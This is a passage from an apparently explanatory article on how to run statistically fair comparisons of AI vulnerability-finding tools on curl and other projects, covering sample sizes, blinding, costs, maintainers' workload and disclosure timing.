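which comes to 95 when *p*₁ is 0.4 and *p*₂ is 0.6. This treats the flaws as independent, but flaws in the same project share programmers, languages and testing habits, so a tool that finds one is more likely to find the others. With *m* flaws per project, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* measures how alike the results within a project are. The last column of the table assumes 20 flaws per project and an *r* of 0.1.

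| True recall of the two set-ups | Flaws needed if independent | Flaws needed if clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 21 | About 60 |
| 40% and 60% | 95 | About 275 |
| 45% and 55% | 389 | About 1,130 |

Spreading the flaws over more projects reduces the number needed. With only five flaws per project, distinguishing a 40% detection rate from a 60% rate takes about 133 flaws. Repeated runs are no substitute for more flaws, because running a tool ten times on ten flaws shows how reliably it finds those ten, not how it would do on a hundred.

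A test that needs 95 flaws per set-up can use the same 95 for both, rather than 190 in total. Comparing the results flaw by flaw can lower the number further. The test needs about 37 flaws if the better set-up finds everything the other does and more, but about 100 if the two find flaws independently.

Tal and colleagues used both matching and clustering to compare two models in Claude Code. Opus 5 found 14 flaws that Sonnet 5 missed, and missed two that Sonnet 5 found. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Opus 5's lead was 12.2 points, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 19.7, calculated by resampling whole applications instead of single flaws.

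An interaction between harness and model is a difference between two differences, so detecting a 20-point interaction takes roughly twice as many flaws in each cell of the grid as detecting a 20-point gap between two cells. A small test may therefore detect a harness effect without enough data to show whether that effect depends on the model.

### The August curl comparison as a fair test

AISLE searched curl in August 2026, after Mythos, ZeroPath and Codex Security had publicly found nothing, but Fort doesn't mention AISLE publicly announcing its search in advance. If AISLE had also found nothing, the comparison might never have been published. Registering the search beforehand would have removed this doubt.

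A fair version would have four set-ups. Mythos would run in Claude Code and in AISLE's harness, and so would the model that AISLE normally uses. ZeroPath and Codex Security could take part as products, but they would not help to separate AISLE's harness from its model. The test would then go as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, the budget, the closing date and the main score, which is the number of distinct flaws that curl accepts as vulnerabilities.
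2. Independent operators receive the same version of curl's code, its documentation and its disclosure policy. AISLE and Anthropic may configure their tools beforehand, on other projects.
3. All four set-ups start at the same time, make ten runs each within equal budgets, and cannot see one another's findings.
4. An intermediary merges the duplicates, rewrites the reports in one format and puts them in random order.
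5. Curl's security team judges the whole pool by a single threshold.
6. The organisers publish every verdict, failed run and cost, whichever set-up wins.

Blinding would be particularly valuable at curl because the team knows AISLE well. The project has used AISLE's tool since February, and Stenberg notes that AISLE's employees have written several dozen changes to curl's code. The team may judge AISLE's reports as it judges everyone else's, but outsiders could be more confident of that if the reports didn't show who sent them.

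The design can't correct for earlier searches. AISLE and Mythos had both already searched curl, so the bugs each had found would be gone before the comparison began. The organisers could reduce this effect by adding projects that none of the tools had searched.

A fair test would need projects besides curl. Suppose AISLE's set-up found six flaws in curl that Mythos in Claude Code missed, and Mythos found none that AISLE's set-up missed. If the flaws were independent, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time, so it would be reasonable evidence of a difference on curl. But curl had only ten CVEs pending at the end of August. With ten flaws per project and the clustering assumed above, distinguishing a recall of 40% from one of 60% would take about 180 flaws, or 18 projects like curl.

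### What a fair test costs

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost up to $20,000, so running ten searches of that size on one project in each of four set-ups could cost $800,000 in computing alone. Testers could save money by searching smaller programs or running shorter searches, although a short search might not show the advantage of a harness designed for long ones.

Maintainers would have to do much of the work. If each of the four curl set-ups produced 29 distinct reports, as AISLE did in August, the team would have 116 to assess. At three hours each, that is 348 hours, or nearly nine working weeks for one person, though duplicates across set-ups would reduce the total. The team can't set the reports aside. Stenberg explains that AI reports are typically accurate, that ignoring real flaws would betray curl's users, and that some maintainers have contracts to provide secure releases.

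Testers should get a project's agreement first, and preferably pay for the work. Paid reviewers could remove obvious mistakes before the maintainers see the reports. Receiving many reports at once can also strain a team. When Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent 45 together, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, filed them one by one over several days to soften the effect on the team. Rewriting the reports to hide which system produced them would also bring them closer to what curl asks for, which is brief explanations in a person's own words instead of long AI-generated text.

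The duty to disclose flaws conflicts with keeping the searches separate. Curl's policy now allows anyone to report a problem rated below HIGH severity as a public issue, where a rival tool's operator could read it. Holding all reports until the deadline prevents this but leaves users exposed for longer. A reasonable compromise is to keep the search short and report any apparently HIGH or CRITICAL flaw privately to the maintainers at once. The tester would record which set-up found the flaw and when. The other set-ups would continue searching the frozen code and could still get credit for finding it.

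Vendors may refuse to take part or may set conditions. AISLE has not said which model it uses on curl, and a company may not want outsiders to see its prompts. An independent operator could run a sealed copy of the harness and record only its costs and findings, but the harness would have to support another company's model. Contracts can also restrict what testers publish. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published account. Before any results exist, the parties to a fair test need to sign an agreement that the organisers will publish all of them.

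### When an unequal comparison is enough

Few maintainers can run a test like this, and many don't need one. If a project already uses Mythos, its maintainers can run AISLE's product afterwards and count the new flaws it finds. This order is unfair to AISLE as a test of ability, but it is right for deciding whether to add a second tool. The maintainers should also count false alarms and review time, and try the product on the project's own code.

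One confirmed flaw is enough to prove, without a control group, that a system can find flaws of that kind with the help it had. Provos's results with GLM 5.1 are useful evidence of this sort.

A difference in test conditions can strengthen a result when it works against the winner. If a general agent with a smaller budget finds more flaws than a security harness, extra spending can't explain its success. The testers still have to check that no other difference favoured the agent, such as a newer model or a more lenient judge.
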